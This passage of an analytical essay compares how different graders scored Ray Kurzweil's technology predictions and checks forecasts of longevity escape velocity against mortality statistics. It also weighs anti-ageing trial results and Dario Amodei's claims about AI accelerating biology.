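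The assessors were unanimous on five statements, all of which they judged false. Armstrong noted that Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality had hurt his results badly. Kurzweil had expected people to wear glasses and contact lenses that beamed images onto the retina, and to step into booths where simulated touch was completely convincing.

Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* includes the two statements that assessors rated most accurate. The first, with a mean mark of 1.3, was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." The second, at 1.4, was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, while databases recorded practically every move they made. Armstrong defended both. He pointed out that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, so it was not obvious that poverty would still be an issue. Even so,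 the first statement predicts that something would stay the same, and it does not depend on accelerating returns.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. An unusually large share of assessors answered "cannot decide" to this statement. Anatomists had long known this, so it was hard to see what he was predicting.

### Seven per cent

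The lowest score comes from Dan Luu, a programmer who in 2022 published an essay on futurists' records. Peter Diamandis had repeated the 86% figure and cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, so Luu found the version of the list online at the time and graded it himself. He judged 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. With the borderline cases he had left out, the result was 7 of 62, or 11%.

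| Grader | Material | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 assessors | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 predictions, most of them for 2019 | 7% | 93% |

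The volunteers' figures are shares of judgements, including those marked "weakly" true or false. Luu thinks such totals are meaningless because assessors could skip statements. His objection is reasonable for 2009, where by his count the volunteers made only 506 judgements, equivalent to about three people assessing every statement. It is weak for 2019, because the 24 people who marked every statement supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 judgements, and Armstrong found that leaving out the four assessors with gaps in their marking made no real difference.

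Luu is right that 12% of judgements is not the same as 12% of statements. When he averaged the marks for each 2019 statement and rounded the result, only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) were rated "true". But averaging pulls marks towards the middle from both ends of the scale, so the same method rates only 32 statements (30%) "false", although 52% of the judgements were "false". Anyone who cites the 3% should also cite the 30%.

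### How the rules change the score

Part of the gap arises because the graders assessed different predictions. Kurzweil graded only his predictions for 2009, while most of the Wikipedia list is about 2019. Armstrong's volunteers rated 42% of the 2009 predictions true or weakly true but only 24% of the 2019 ones, so a list that leans towards 2019 will score lower whoever grades it. The Wikipedia list also includes a voice-activated typewriter that Kurzweil expected by 1985.

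Graders also divide the text differently. Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and later split the book's predictions for that year into 172 statements. Suppose a paragraph contains four claims, each with an independent 70% chance of being true. If the grader marks each claim separately, the expected score is 70%. If the grader marks the whole paragraph and every claim must be true, it is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If two true claims are enough, it is 92%.

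Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong marked ten of the paragraphs himself and found five true to some extent. A reader marked the same ten but required every part to be basically right, and found only one or two true. He thought this rule was the main reason for the difference, and that scoring each sentence separately would have given Kurzweil a better result.

Splitting a prediction can also give a forecaster credit for trivial truths. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then wondered why they were separate. The second only required local roads to stay mostly as they were. Luu makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's hits, which include continued economic growth and the wide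 use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading in 1999.

Excluding a prediction can also lower Kurzweil's score. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would perform a trillion calculations per second by 2009. Luu concedes that this was technically true, but he thinks peak speed is a silly measure and leaves the prediction out of his count. Counting it as correct would have raised Kurzweil's score from 4 of 59 to 5 of 60.

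Graders can also disagree about how late a prediction can come true and still count as correct. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 the top supercomputers would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second, his estimate of the brain's capacity. He marked this essentially correct because IBM was building a machine that fast, due to begin operating in 2012. The IBM system he cited as already running performed a little over one quadrillion. When growth is exponential, the same error can be described as a three-year delay, which sounds minor, or as a shortfall of more than tenfold, which sounds serious.

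Luu gives no credit for near misses. Armstrong falls between Luu and Kurzweil, since in his own marking he accepted anything that had happened by the end of 2011. Kurzweil's tolerance is the hardest to defend, because in 2010 he counted some events that had not yet happened, so his grades relied partly on new forecasts.

### One sentence, two rulebooks

Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 computers with high-resolution displays would come in many sizes, some as small as a ring, a pin or a credit card and the largest like a thin book. His own marking goes roughly as follows:

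1. Book-sized computers exist, including e-readers.
2. The iPod nano has a screen and is not much larger than a credit card.
3. Companies sell wrist computers, and wearable computing is a growing field.
4. The rest should follow soon, so the prediction is essentially correct and counts towards the 86%.

Luu marked Wikipedia's summary, which says that people use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books:

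1. The sentence names four sizes and joins them with "and".
2. Only the book-sized computer existed in 2009.
3. All four are required, so the prediction is false.

A third person grading the prediction could split the sentence into four parts and give Kurzweil one hit, or two if the iPod counts as a credit card. The same sentence could therefore score anything from zero to full marks, even though nobody disputes which gadgets were on sale. More than fifteen years later, people wear electronic rings, but not ones with high-resolution screens, so Kurzweil's fourth step was a mistake.

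Many of the other disputes are about a single word. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" by 2009 and marked this correct. Rennie called them a niche product. Both men cited much the same forecast, that by 2015 such chips would have about 6% of the market outside computer memory, though Kurzweil applied the figure to the whole market.

Kurzweil also counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as correct, because some existed and he had not claimed that they would be common. Luu replied that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999. If use by a few specialists counts, the prediction was already true when Kurzweil made it.

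But strict graders are not always literal. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 cables "are disappearing", and he marked this correct because wireless devices were spreading. Luu marked it false because cables were still everywhere in 2022. The literal reading favours Kurzweil, because he wrote that cables were disappearing, not that they would be gone.

These differences roughly explain the drop from 86% to 7%. The drop from 86% to 42% comes mostly from a change of judge. Armstrong's volunteers marked much the same material and could give partial credit, yet they found half as many successes. The drop from 42% to 24% comes with the move from predictions for 2009 to predictions for 2019. Counting only outright "true" judgements lowers the figure to 12%, and Luu's list and his rule about "and" probably explain the remaining drop to 7%.

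Kurzweil gave his own predictions a score of 86%, about twice what anyone else has found, but this doesn't prove that he was cheating. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers may not have known how far the newest technology had spread, while Kurzweil may have overestimated it. He followed these industries closely, which helped him as a judge, but he also had a reputation and a theory to protect.

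### Is he right but late?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the future right but the dates wrong. Armstrong suggested two ways to test this. If Kurzweil is consistently ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does, most of them should be true in 2039, because he made them twenty years ahead. His predictions for 2009 can't distinguish the two ideas, since under both they should be true in 2019. One reader gave the first idea about a 15% chance and the second about 25%. Armstrong expected no consistent pattern.

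A higher score in 2029 would not be enough to support the defence. Most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so the score can hardly fall, and any long list of plausible inventions would improve in the same way. The defence holds only if the predictions come true after a fairly constant delay. Chess is already an exception, because Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world champion in 1998 and, as Fortune noted, it happened in 1997.

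Four of his statements about computing and AI show how uneven the delays have been. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would use computers through speech and gestures instead of keyboards, mostly by talking to assistants whose personalities they could choose. Luu marked this false because of the word "instead". By 2026 ChatGPT and its rivals can hold a spoken conversation on almost any subject, which no product could do in 2019, so the capability arrived only a few years late. But people still do most office work with a keyboard, so the statement as worded remains false.

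Translation has taken longer. Kurzweil expected telephones that translated between speakers of different languages in the early 2000s. When he graded himself in 2010 he pointed to smartphone apps that had appeared at the end of 2009, but Luu thought that even in 2022 the results were comically bad, though of some help to a tourist. Apple added live translation of phone calls to the iPhone in 2025. If that satisfies the prediction, it came true fifteen to twenty years late. (Luu did accept a vaguer prediction for 2019, that translation would be of much higher quality and in routine use, but he called it basically meaningless.)

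Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would make their own art and music, with "virtual artists" in every field. Luu thought this was perhaps technically true by then but not even close in spirit. In 2026 anyone can have a commercial program make a picture, a song or a short film, and the prediction looks much better. A sceptic could still object that these programs make what customers request rather than art of their own.

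The prediction about computing power is the most exact and the hardest to settle. Kurzweil said that by 2019 a computer costing $4,000 in 1999 money, or roughly $8,000 today, would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second. Luu refused to grade this because there are many kinds of calculation. At 2025 launch prices, $8,000 buys four of Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics cards. Together they reach about 2% of Kurzweil's figure at ordinary 32-bit precision and, by Nvidia's ratings, about two-thirds of it at the very low precision that AI models can use. The prediction is still unmet in 2026, but how close it is depends on the kind of calculation, which Kurzweil did not specify.

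No single correction fits all four predictions, or his predictions that by 2019 the law would ban people from driving on highways without a computer's help and carbon nanotube circuits would have replaced silicon, which has not begun to happen. One reader who looked back in 2020 thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. That assessment fits poorly with his law of accelerating returns, which is mainly a theory about hardware.

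A better argument in Kurzweil's favour is that a forecaster whose bold predictions all come true ten years late has still seen something that other people missed. Luu accepts this in principle, but replies that only the bold predictions should then count. If someone makes forty safe predictions and twenty-two wild ones, and the only ones that come true are seven of the safe ones, the forecaster deserves no credit for boldness. Boldness is difficult to judge in hindsight, though. Rennie played down Kurzweil's 1990 forecast of an online society because France's Minitel network already had almost three million terminals by 1987, yet few people in 1990 were planning their lives around the internet.

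### The 2029 forecast

Kurzweil's best-known open prediction is that AI will reach human level by 2029. His test is Alan Turing's, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and hidden people and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software pioneer Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass by 2029. The $20,000 stake will go to a foundation of the winner's choice.

Under the rules the two men negotiated, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and it must also do well when the judges rank all four candidates by how human they seem. This test is far more demanding than a few minutes of chat, but it is narrower than most definitions of AGI because a machine could pass without being able to do most people's jobs.

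The forecast therefore has an event, a date, a criterion and judges, which few other forecasts have. Kurzweil gave the same year for it in 2010 as in 2002, whereas his dates for longevity escape velocity have changed.

He has, however, explained in advance why missing the deadline might not count against him. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but argues that his own vision would be "essentially correct", since Kapor implies that a pass is centuries away, if it ever happens. That is a fair comparison of the two men's views, and a four-year error in a forecast made twenty-seven years ahead would be small. But Kurzweil has not said how late a pass could come before he would accept that he was wrong. Under the "right but late" defence, a constant ten-year delay would move the date to 2039. If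 everything takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, it would be 2059.

Kurzweil also predicted how AI would come to pass as human. In Rennie's account, researchers would first reverse engineer the human brain and then build the AI. Today's language models learn mainly from text, and nobody reverse engineered a brain to make them. The method doesn't affect who wins the bet, and Luu also gave futurists credit when the right thing happened for the wrong reason. He notes that a stricter grader would not, so such a grader could mark Kurzweil's prediction wrong even if he won the bet.

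## Predicted dates for the end of ageing, set against death rates

Kurzweil has not changed his date for human-level AI, but his date for longevity escape velocity has moved from 2011 to 2032. In a 2001 essay he estimated that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life and predicted that "we will be adding more than a year every year within ten years." As Luu points out, that prediction alone could refer to life expectancy at birth, but Kurzweil later explained that he meant the years a person has left. The latest date Luu found was 2029, in a prediction from 2016. In 2026 Kurzweil said that by 2032 people would "get back at least a year" for each year they live, according to The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?*.

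Aubrey de Grey, the biological theorist who introduced the idea of escape velocity, was more cautious. In *Escape Velocity* (2004), he thought that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. In 2011 he gave a 50% chance of bringing ageing under decisive medical control within about 25 years, and in 2021 he gave the same chance of reaching escape velocity by 2036.

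| Who | Said in | Date given | Wording or claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2001 | 2011 | "more than a year every year within ten years" |
| Kurzweil | 2016 | 2029 | Unbounded life expectancy, in Luu's paraphrase |
| Kurzweil | 2026 | 2032 | "get back at least a year" |
| De Grey | 2004 | 2029 at the earliest | No effective human therapies for "at least 25 years" |
| De Grey | 2011 | About 2036 | Even odds of decisive control over ageing |
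| De Grey | 2021 | 2036 | 50% chance of escape velocity |
| Diamandis | 2025 | Soon after 2030 | Escape velocity within reach for those who avoid dying "from something stupid" |
| Diamandis | 2025 | 2050 | A "failure" if everyone has not gained 20 to 30 healthy years |
| Bryan Johnson | By 2026 | 2039 | Immortality |

Between 2001 and 2016, Kurzweil's date moved 18 years later, a slippage of 1.2 years per year. Between 2016 and 2026 it moved another three years, a slippage of 0.3. Over the whole period it moved 21 years in 25, a slippage of 0.84. Luu's complaint that Kurzweil postpones the date by more than a year per year was right up to 2016, but the wait has since shrunk from thirteen years to six. If the slippage stays at 0.84, the date will arrive in 37.5 years, in about 2063. At 0.3 it will arrive in less than nine years. Two revisions are too few to tell which rate better predicts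 future delays.

Kurzweil gave at least one more date between the first two. He told IT professionals in Phoenix that the turning point would come "within a decade and a half", according to Computerworld's *Human race on the verge of a massive upgrade*. The article describes him as the author of a book published in 2005, so the date can't have been earlier than 2020. Only the 2011 date has clearly failed so far. He replaced the 2029 date three years before it came due, but anyone tracking these predictions should still check it in 2029.

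De Grey's 2004 statement is mostly a prediction of the earliest possible date, and it has held so far. In 2011 and 2021 he gave practically the same date for even odds. In 2004 he also made the bolder prediction that within ten years scientists would probably be able to treble the remaining lifespan of mice from a long-lived strain, starting treatment at two-thirds of their normal lifespan. Nobody had done so by 2014, but his prediction depended on funding of perhaps $100 million a year, which never came, so it's hard to count it as a miss.

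Diamandis's second claim is more useful than his first because he said what would count against it. He told the journalist Tad Friend that it would be a failure if everyone did not gain twenty to thirty healthy years within the next twenty-five. That is 0.8 to 1.2 healthy years gained per calendar year, or roughly escape velocity. Friend (2025) also reports in *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* that Diamandis admitted much of the early research "hasn't panned out".

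Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends about $250,000 a year on his own health, believes that AI is close to removing the medical obstacles to immortality, though he concedes that nobody knows exactly how. Nobody will have lived forever by 2039, the date he gives, or by any other year. Even if he is right, the most anyone could observe in 2039 is a death rate that has stopped rising with age.

Scientists who study ageing have made similar predictions. In the 1990s, after researchers found that a mutation in a single gene doubled a worm's lifespan, Gordon Lithgow and Simon Melov wrote predictions on a bar napkin. Lithgow thought mammals' lifespans would double within five years, and Melov thought they would more than double. Melov told Friend that the "five- to ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs has never gotten any closer." By his account, the predicted date has moved back one year for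 each year that has passed, a slippage of 1.

### What escape velocity requires

An adult's risk of dying rises roughly exponentially with age, and over time medicine and better living conditions lower the risk at each age. A simple model combines the two. Let the yearly risk of death at age *x* in year *t* be

*A* · exp(*bx* − *rt*)

where *b* is how fast risk rises with age and *r* is how fast risk at any given age falls over time. Someone born in year *c* is *t* − *c* years old in year *t*. Putting that age into the formula gives the person's own risk as the years pass:

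*A* · exp(−*bc*) · exp((*b* − *r*)*t*)

Only the last factor changes with time. If *r* is smaller than *b*, the person's risk keeps rising, though more slowly than it would without progress. If *r* equals *b*, the risk and the person's remaining life expectancy stay the same for life. If *r* is larger, the risk falls each year.

A common rule of thumb is that the risk of dying doubles every eight years of adult life, so *b* is ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087. Escape velocity therefore requires death rates at every age to fall by 1 − exp(−0.087), or about 8.3%, each year, which halves them every eight years. For example, an 88-year-old today has twice the risk of an 80-year-old, so the death rate at 88 has to halve in eight years for today's 80-year-olds to be in no more danger when they reach that age. For them to be equally safe at 96, the death rate at 96 has to fall to a quarter of today's level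 in 16 years.

De Grey used the same argument in 2004 and arrived at about 10% a year, which is probably closer than 8.3% to the fall needed at the ages when most people die. *The aftermath of COVID-19*, a study of older people in the Nordic countries, gives death rates for Sweden in 2019 of 15.7 per 1,000 at ages 70 to 74 and 194.5 per 1,000 at ages 90 to 94. Between those ages the rate doubles about every five and a half years. Death rates would have to fall by nearly 12% a year to cancel that rise, so the 8.3% threshold favours the optimists.

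### How fast death rates are falling

*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) covers deaths in 450 regions of thirteen Western European countries, home to about 400 million people. It calculates how fast the chance of dying within each of three age ranges fell between 1992 and 2019. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* gives worldwide death rates up to 2023, adjusted for the changing mix of ages. The table compares these declines, and Sweden's, with the 8.3% that escape velocity requires.

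| Population | Period | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, ages 35–54 | 2010–19 | 2.4% (men), 1.8% (women) |
| Western Europe, ages 55–74 | 2010–19 | 1.2% (men), 0.7% (women) |
| Western Europe, ages 75–84 | 2010–19 | 1.4% (men), 1.4% (women) |
| Sweden, five-year age groups from 70 to 94 | 2015–22 | 0.7% to 1.2% |
| World, all ages | 1950–2023 | 1.5% |
| **Needed for escape velocity** | **Indefinitely** | **8.3%** |

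The fastest of these declines is less than a third of the rate needed for escape velocity, and the slowest is about a twelfth. Worldwide, the adjusted death rate fell by two-thirds in 73 years, a fall that would take less than 13 years at 8.3% a year.

In the model, each year of progress raises the age at which people reach any given risk of death by *r*/*b* years. If death rates fall by 1.4% a year, that age rises by about 0.16 years, or two months, each year. *Mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 Pandemic* fits a similar model to German data. Its results imply that the most common age at death rises by about 14 years per century for women and 21 for men, whereas escape velocity would require 100.

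These figures also cast doubt on the starting points of some predictions. In 2001, Kurzweil put the gain in life expectancy at "almost a half a year every year", well above the figures Luu found of about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which can't continue once they have caught up. The News International's explanation of the 2032 forecast assumes a gain similar to Kurzweil's, with people currently getting back about five months for each year they live. In the Western European regions, life expectancy at birth rose by 55 days for men and 35 for women between 2018 and 2019.

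A single year's fall in death rates can be mistaken for escape velocity. In Sweden, death rates for every age group over 80 fell by between 9% and 12% in 2021, mostly because they were returning to normal after the pandemic had pushed them up the year before. In 2022 they were level or higher. Checking Kurzweil's date therefore means looking for several good years in a row and ignoring a single good year after a bad one.

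### Why people would still die

Escape velocity stops a person's risk of death from rising, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose everyone in a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, roughly the risk for people in early middle age in a long-lived country. After *n* years, 0.999*ⁿ* of them are still alive. Half the group would therefore be dead after ln(0.5)/ln(0.999), or about 693, years, even though nobody in it was ageing in the usual sense.

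According to *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026), Kurzweil claims that ageing would no longer make death inevitable, but accepts that people would still die from accidents, violence, disasters and infections.

People who are already old would gain far less than seven centuries. At the 2019 Swedish death rate for ages 80 to 84, about 5.2% a year, half of a group would be dead in thirteen years if the risk stayed constant, compared with about eight years under normal ageing. At the rate for people in their early seventies, it would take 44 years. To give the very old centuries of life, treatments would have to make them biologically younger, and death rates would have to fall faster than escape velocity requires.

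In 2004, de Grey compared ageing to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack. Someone who starts the engine early enough flies away, while someone who starts it a little lower down hits the ground. He calculated that if death rates at all ages fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. This is why enthusiasts care so much whether the predicted date is 2032 or 2042. One of Diamandis's business partners told Friend that Diamandis, then 64, "could live forever, or he could miss by a year".

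### Are the gains slowing down?

The best-known challenge to these hopes came in October 2024, when S. Jay Olshansky of the University of Illinois Chicago and three colleagues published a paper in *Nature Aging*. They examined the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), plus Hong Kong and the United States. They used life expectancy figures for 1990 to 2019 from a database maintained by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, according to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*. Life expectancy in a given year is how long a newborn would live on average if that year's death rates never changed.

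The researchers tested for "radical life extension", which they defined as a gain in life expectancy of about three years per decade. Rich countries gained that much for most of the twentieth century, according to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*. The term is confusing in this debate because 0.3 years per year is less than a third of escape velocity. In every population studied except South Korea and Hong Kong, life expectancy rose more slowly in the most recent decade than in the 1990s. Olshansky and his colleagues concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. They thought a return to the old pace was implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself.

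Other researchers have since found a slowdown too. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021* reports that life expectancy rose by an average of 0.23 years per year between 1990 and 2011, and by 0.15 between 2011 and 2019. Improvements slowed in every country it covers except Norway, largely because deaths from heart disease and cancer fell more slowly. Kurzweil's theory required gains of more than a year per year in that decade, which followed his first deadline.

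Bonnet and colleagues gave the most direct published reply, arguing that national averages obscure the gains that are still possible. When they ranked their 450 regions by life expectancy each year, the slowdown was concentrated in the lowest-ranked regions. In the lowest tenth, male life expectancy rose by 129 days per year in the 1990s but only 59 in the 2010s. In the top tenth, gains fell much less, from 90 days to 77 for men and from 60 to 44 for women. Male life expectancy in each year's leading region rose by 96 days per year in the 2010s. They conclude that human life expectancy has not reached its limit.

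Their evidence against a fixed ceiling is good, though describing the leading regions as "remarkably stable" slightly overstates the stability of the women's figures. Olshansky's claim was about the pace of improvement, and the two papers differ little on that. Even the record region's gain of 96 days per year, just over a quarter of a year, is slightly less than what Olshansky calls radical.

In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to forecast the remaining deaths among people born in each year in 23 rich countries. They followed each birth year separately because ordinary life expectancy mixes the death rates of people born in different years. Between the people born in 1900 and those born in 1938, the highest national life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year. If that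 had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gains are 37% to 52% slower, and no birth year is forecast to reach an average of 100.

Forecasts of this kind have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested their methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are largely known. Some of the methods underestimated how long these people would live. For the leading countries, the errors were 13% to 79% as large as the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, excluding one method whose errors were too uncertain. At the top of that range, past bias could account for most of the predicted slowdown, but not all of it.

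A stronger reason to believe in the slowdown is that much of it has already happened. In Switzerland, which often ranks first, 54% of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five and 70% from deaths before twenty. Child deaths fell so far during the twentieth century that few are left to prevent. Even if future death rates fell twice as fast as expected, the average gain would be 0.32 years for each later birth year, well below the 0.52 of the earlier period.

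### A bet that ends in 2150

In 2000, Olshansky bet against Steven Austad, a biologist who studies ageing and who had said that the first person to live to 150 was probably already alive. Each put $150 into an investment fund, and each added another $150 in 2016. Austad's heirs will get the money if someone reaches 150 by 2150 and is still of sound mind; otherwise, Olshansky's heirs will get it. If the fund earned 10% a year, the original $300 alone would be worth almost half a billion dollars by 2150.

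The bet has a clear event, date and criterion, and Austad needs only one person to reach 150 to win. The longest confirmed human life is still that of Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 aged 122. At such ages, a person's chance of surviving each further year seems to be roughly one in two. If so, someone aged 122 has a 1 in 2²⁸ chance of reaching 150, or about 1 in 270 million. Without a treatment that changes ageing itself, Austad will almost certainly lose. If de Grey is right about the cliff, however, many others may reach 150 soon after the first person does.

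Neither man is likely to live to see the result, so this is a poor test of anyone's judgement in the meantime. Austad's forecast is much more cautious than escape velocity by 2032, but he still expects medicine to do something it has never done.

### Do past death rates tell us anything about new treatments?

The best reply to the demographers is that their data come from medicine that wasn't designed to repair ageing. Vaccines, antibiotics and clean water kept children alive, and later treatments for heart disease kept older people alive. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, argues that doctors have extended life by treating one disease at a time, whereas treatments that slow ageing in animals postpone many diseases at once and also extend maximum lifespan. A scientist interviewed for Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *life expectancy may be reaching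 upper limits for now* accepts that there is a "glass mortality floor" with current medicine, but says we can't know from past data whether it will break.

A century of data on preventing early deaths is weak evidence about drugs that work in a new way, and Olshansky's own conclusion makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing. Andrade and colleagues' finding about child deaths supports this point, because progress against infant mortality is almost no evidence about whether anyone can repair an 80-year-old's arteries.

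But the reply also removes the most common reason for expecting escape velocity soon, which is that life expectancy has risen in the past. Kurzweil got his 2011 date by extending that rise. If past gains came from a different kind of medicine, we can't use them to predict when the new kind will arrive, and optimists need some other reason to choose 2032 over 2132.

De Grey bases his prediction on the idea that early treatments can keep people alive until better ones arrive. He identified seven kinds of damage that build up in ageing bodies and proposed a way to repair or get round each. He reasoned that if the first treatments added 30% to healthy lifespan, recipients would have another twenty years to wait for the second generation, and so on. The argument works only if each generation of treatments arrives before the extra years from the previous one run out. Eric Verdin, who runs the Buck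 Institute for Research on Aging in California, doubts that progress will be fast enough, because the biological problems "get exponentially harder as you go deeper".

De Grey has since given a reason to doubt the first step as well. He told Friend that a treatment must delay every pathway of ageing to extend life, and that someone who delays 90% of them will still die, "probably right on schedule". If so, a treatment that repairs five or six of the seven kinds of damage may extend life very little, and the first generation of treatments would have to repair nearly all the damage before there could be a second.

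### What human trials have shown

By late 2026, no trial had shown that a treatment aimed at ageing itself makes people live longer, partly because such a trial would need many participants and many years. Researchers measure other outcomes instead, and the results so far are modest. In 2020, Unity Biotechnology reported on a drug meant to clear out *senescent* cells, worn-out cells that stop dividing and cause inflammation. In a trial with 183 patients who had painful arthritis of the knee, the drug worked no better than a placebo after twelve weeks.

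Rapamycin, which extends the lives of mice, has done little better. In the PEARL trial, published in 2025, 114 people completed 48 weeks on either a low dose of the drug or a placebo. Rapamycin did not significantly reduce the fat around their organs, which was the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained some lean tissue. Friend also describes a trial by the company Immunis of an injection made from molecules that embryonic stem cells release. Elderly people with arthritic knees gained 6% in leg muscle. That could help them walk, but it is a long way from a lower death rate. (Diamandis's investment fund owns part of Immunis.)

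*Partial reprogramming*, the treatment that best fits the idea of repair, uses some of the proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. It has restored sight in mice after damage to the optic nerve, but reprogramming that goes too far can produce tumours containing teeth and hair. Life Biosciences, a company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, planned to begin the first human trial in 2026, using three of the four usual proteins in patients with either of two diseases of the optic nerve. A good result would be important but would apply only to the eye. Gefen, writing in July, found that most efforts in the field were still studies of cells or animals or preliminary work in people, often on a single disease.

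A larger test is coming from Diamandis's XPRIZE foundation, which offers up to $81 million for a treatment that makes people's muscles, minds and immune systems work as they did twenty years earlier. De Grey had suggested a prize for longevity research to Diamandis in 2007. Teams must show the improvement by 2030 in a one-year trial of healthy people aged 50 to 80. Jamie Justice, the scientist in charge, had told Diamandis that a ten-year improvement in one of the three areas seemed possible, but that improving all three seemed "crazy". Diamandis replied that ten years looked very doable, so they should aim for twenty. More than 600 teams entered, and 100 reached the semi-final in May 2025. Diamandis has no say in the judging because some of his friends and businesses have an interest in the outcome.

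A winning treatment would do something no treatment has done before, but a single improvement of twenty years is different from escape velocity. In the model above, it would cut a person's risk of dying by a factor of 2^(20/8), or almost six, if the risk fell in line with the improvement in function. The risk would then double every eight years again, returning to its original level after twenty years. De Grey doubts that the prize's tests cover enough of ageing to show any effect on lifespan.

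Kurzweil expects to avoid the delay of trials like these by testing treatments on "simulated humans" by 2030, which gives his forecast a milestone that people can check before 2032. Researchers would still need data on real deaths to tell whether the treatments work. If 10,000 people in their early seventies had access to every new therapy from 2032, about 157 of them would die in the first year at Swedish death rates from 2019. Five years later, normal ageing would raise that to about 276 deaths per 10,000 survivors, while at escape velocity it would still be about 157. Such a large difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so even if Kurzweil's date is exactly right, convincing evidence for it would probably not arrive until about 2037.

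## Predictions that AI will cure diseases, set against drugs and trials

Predictions that AI will cure particular diseases are easier to check than predictions that it will end ageing, because a new drug has to pass trials whose size, length and main outcome measure researchers fix in advance. The heads of AI companies rarely mention such trials when they give dates, but they explain why they expect AI to speed up medicine. Enough AI-designed drugs have now entered trials to compare those explanations with some results.

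In the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. The 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" arrives, by which he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory experiments. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

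Amodei thinks the extra intelligence of such a system would help biology a lot, but he doesn't expect it to cure everything immediately. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, data are often poor, the body is very complicated, and the law restricts experiments on people. Even within these limits, he sees room for faster progress. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. One of his examples is CRISPR, an immune system in bacteria that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes.

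Amodei gives several reasons to think that more talent would bring more discoveries like CRISPR gene editing. A small number of researchers make most of them, often more than one each, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Successful projects also often began as afterthoughts with little money. Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years would produce the 50 to 100 years of progress he predicts. He doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress into one year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

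These examples show that a shortage of ideas delayed some famous tools. They are weaker evidence about medicine as a whole, because he chose discoveries in which the idea was the hard part. Turning a tool into a treatment is also slow. Researchers showed in 2012 that they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen point, and regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. He is right that more effective drugs need smaller trials. A drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients, because the number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect. But a trial also has to last long enough for the patients on a placebo to get worse. He cites the covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, but those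 trials finished quickly because so many unvaccinated volunteers caught the virus within a few months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take years however well the drug worked. Amodei accepts this difficulty for drugs against ageing, and hopes that reliable biological markers will show researchers sooner whether those drugs work.

He expects medicine in the compressed century to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's, and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150. He says that he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details will almost certainly be wrong.

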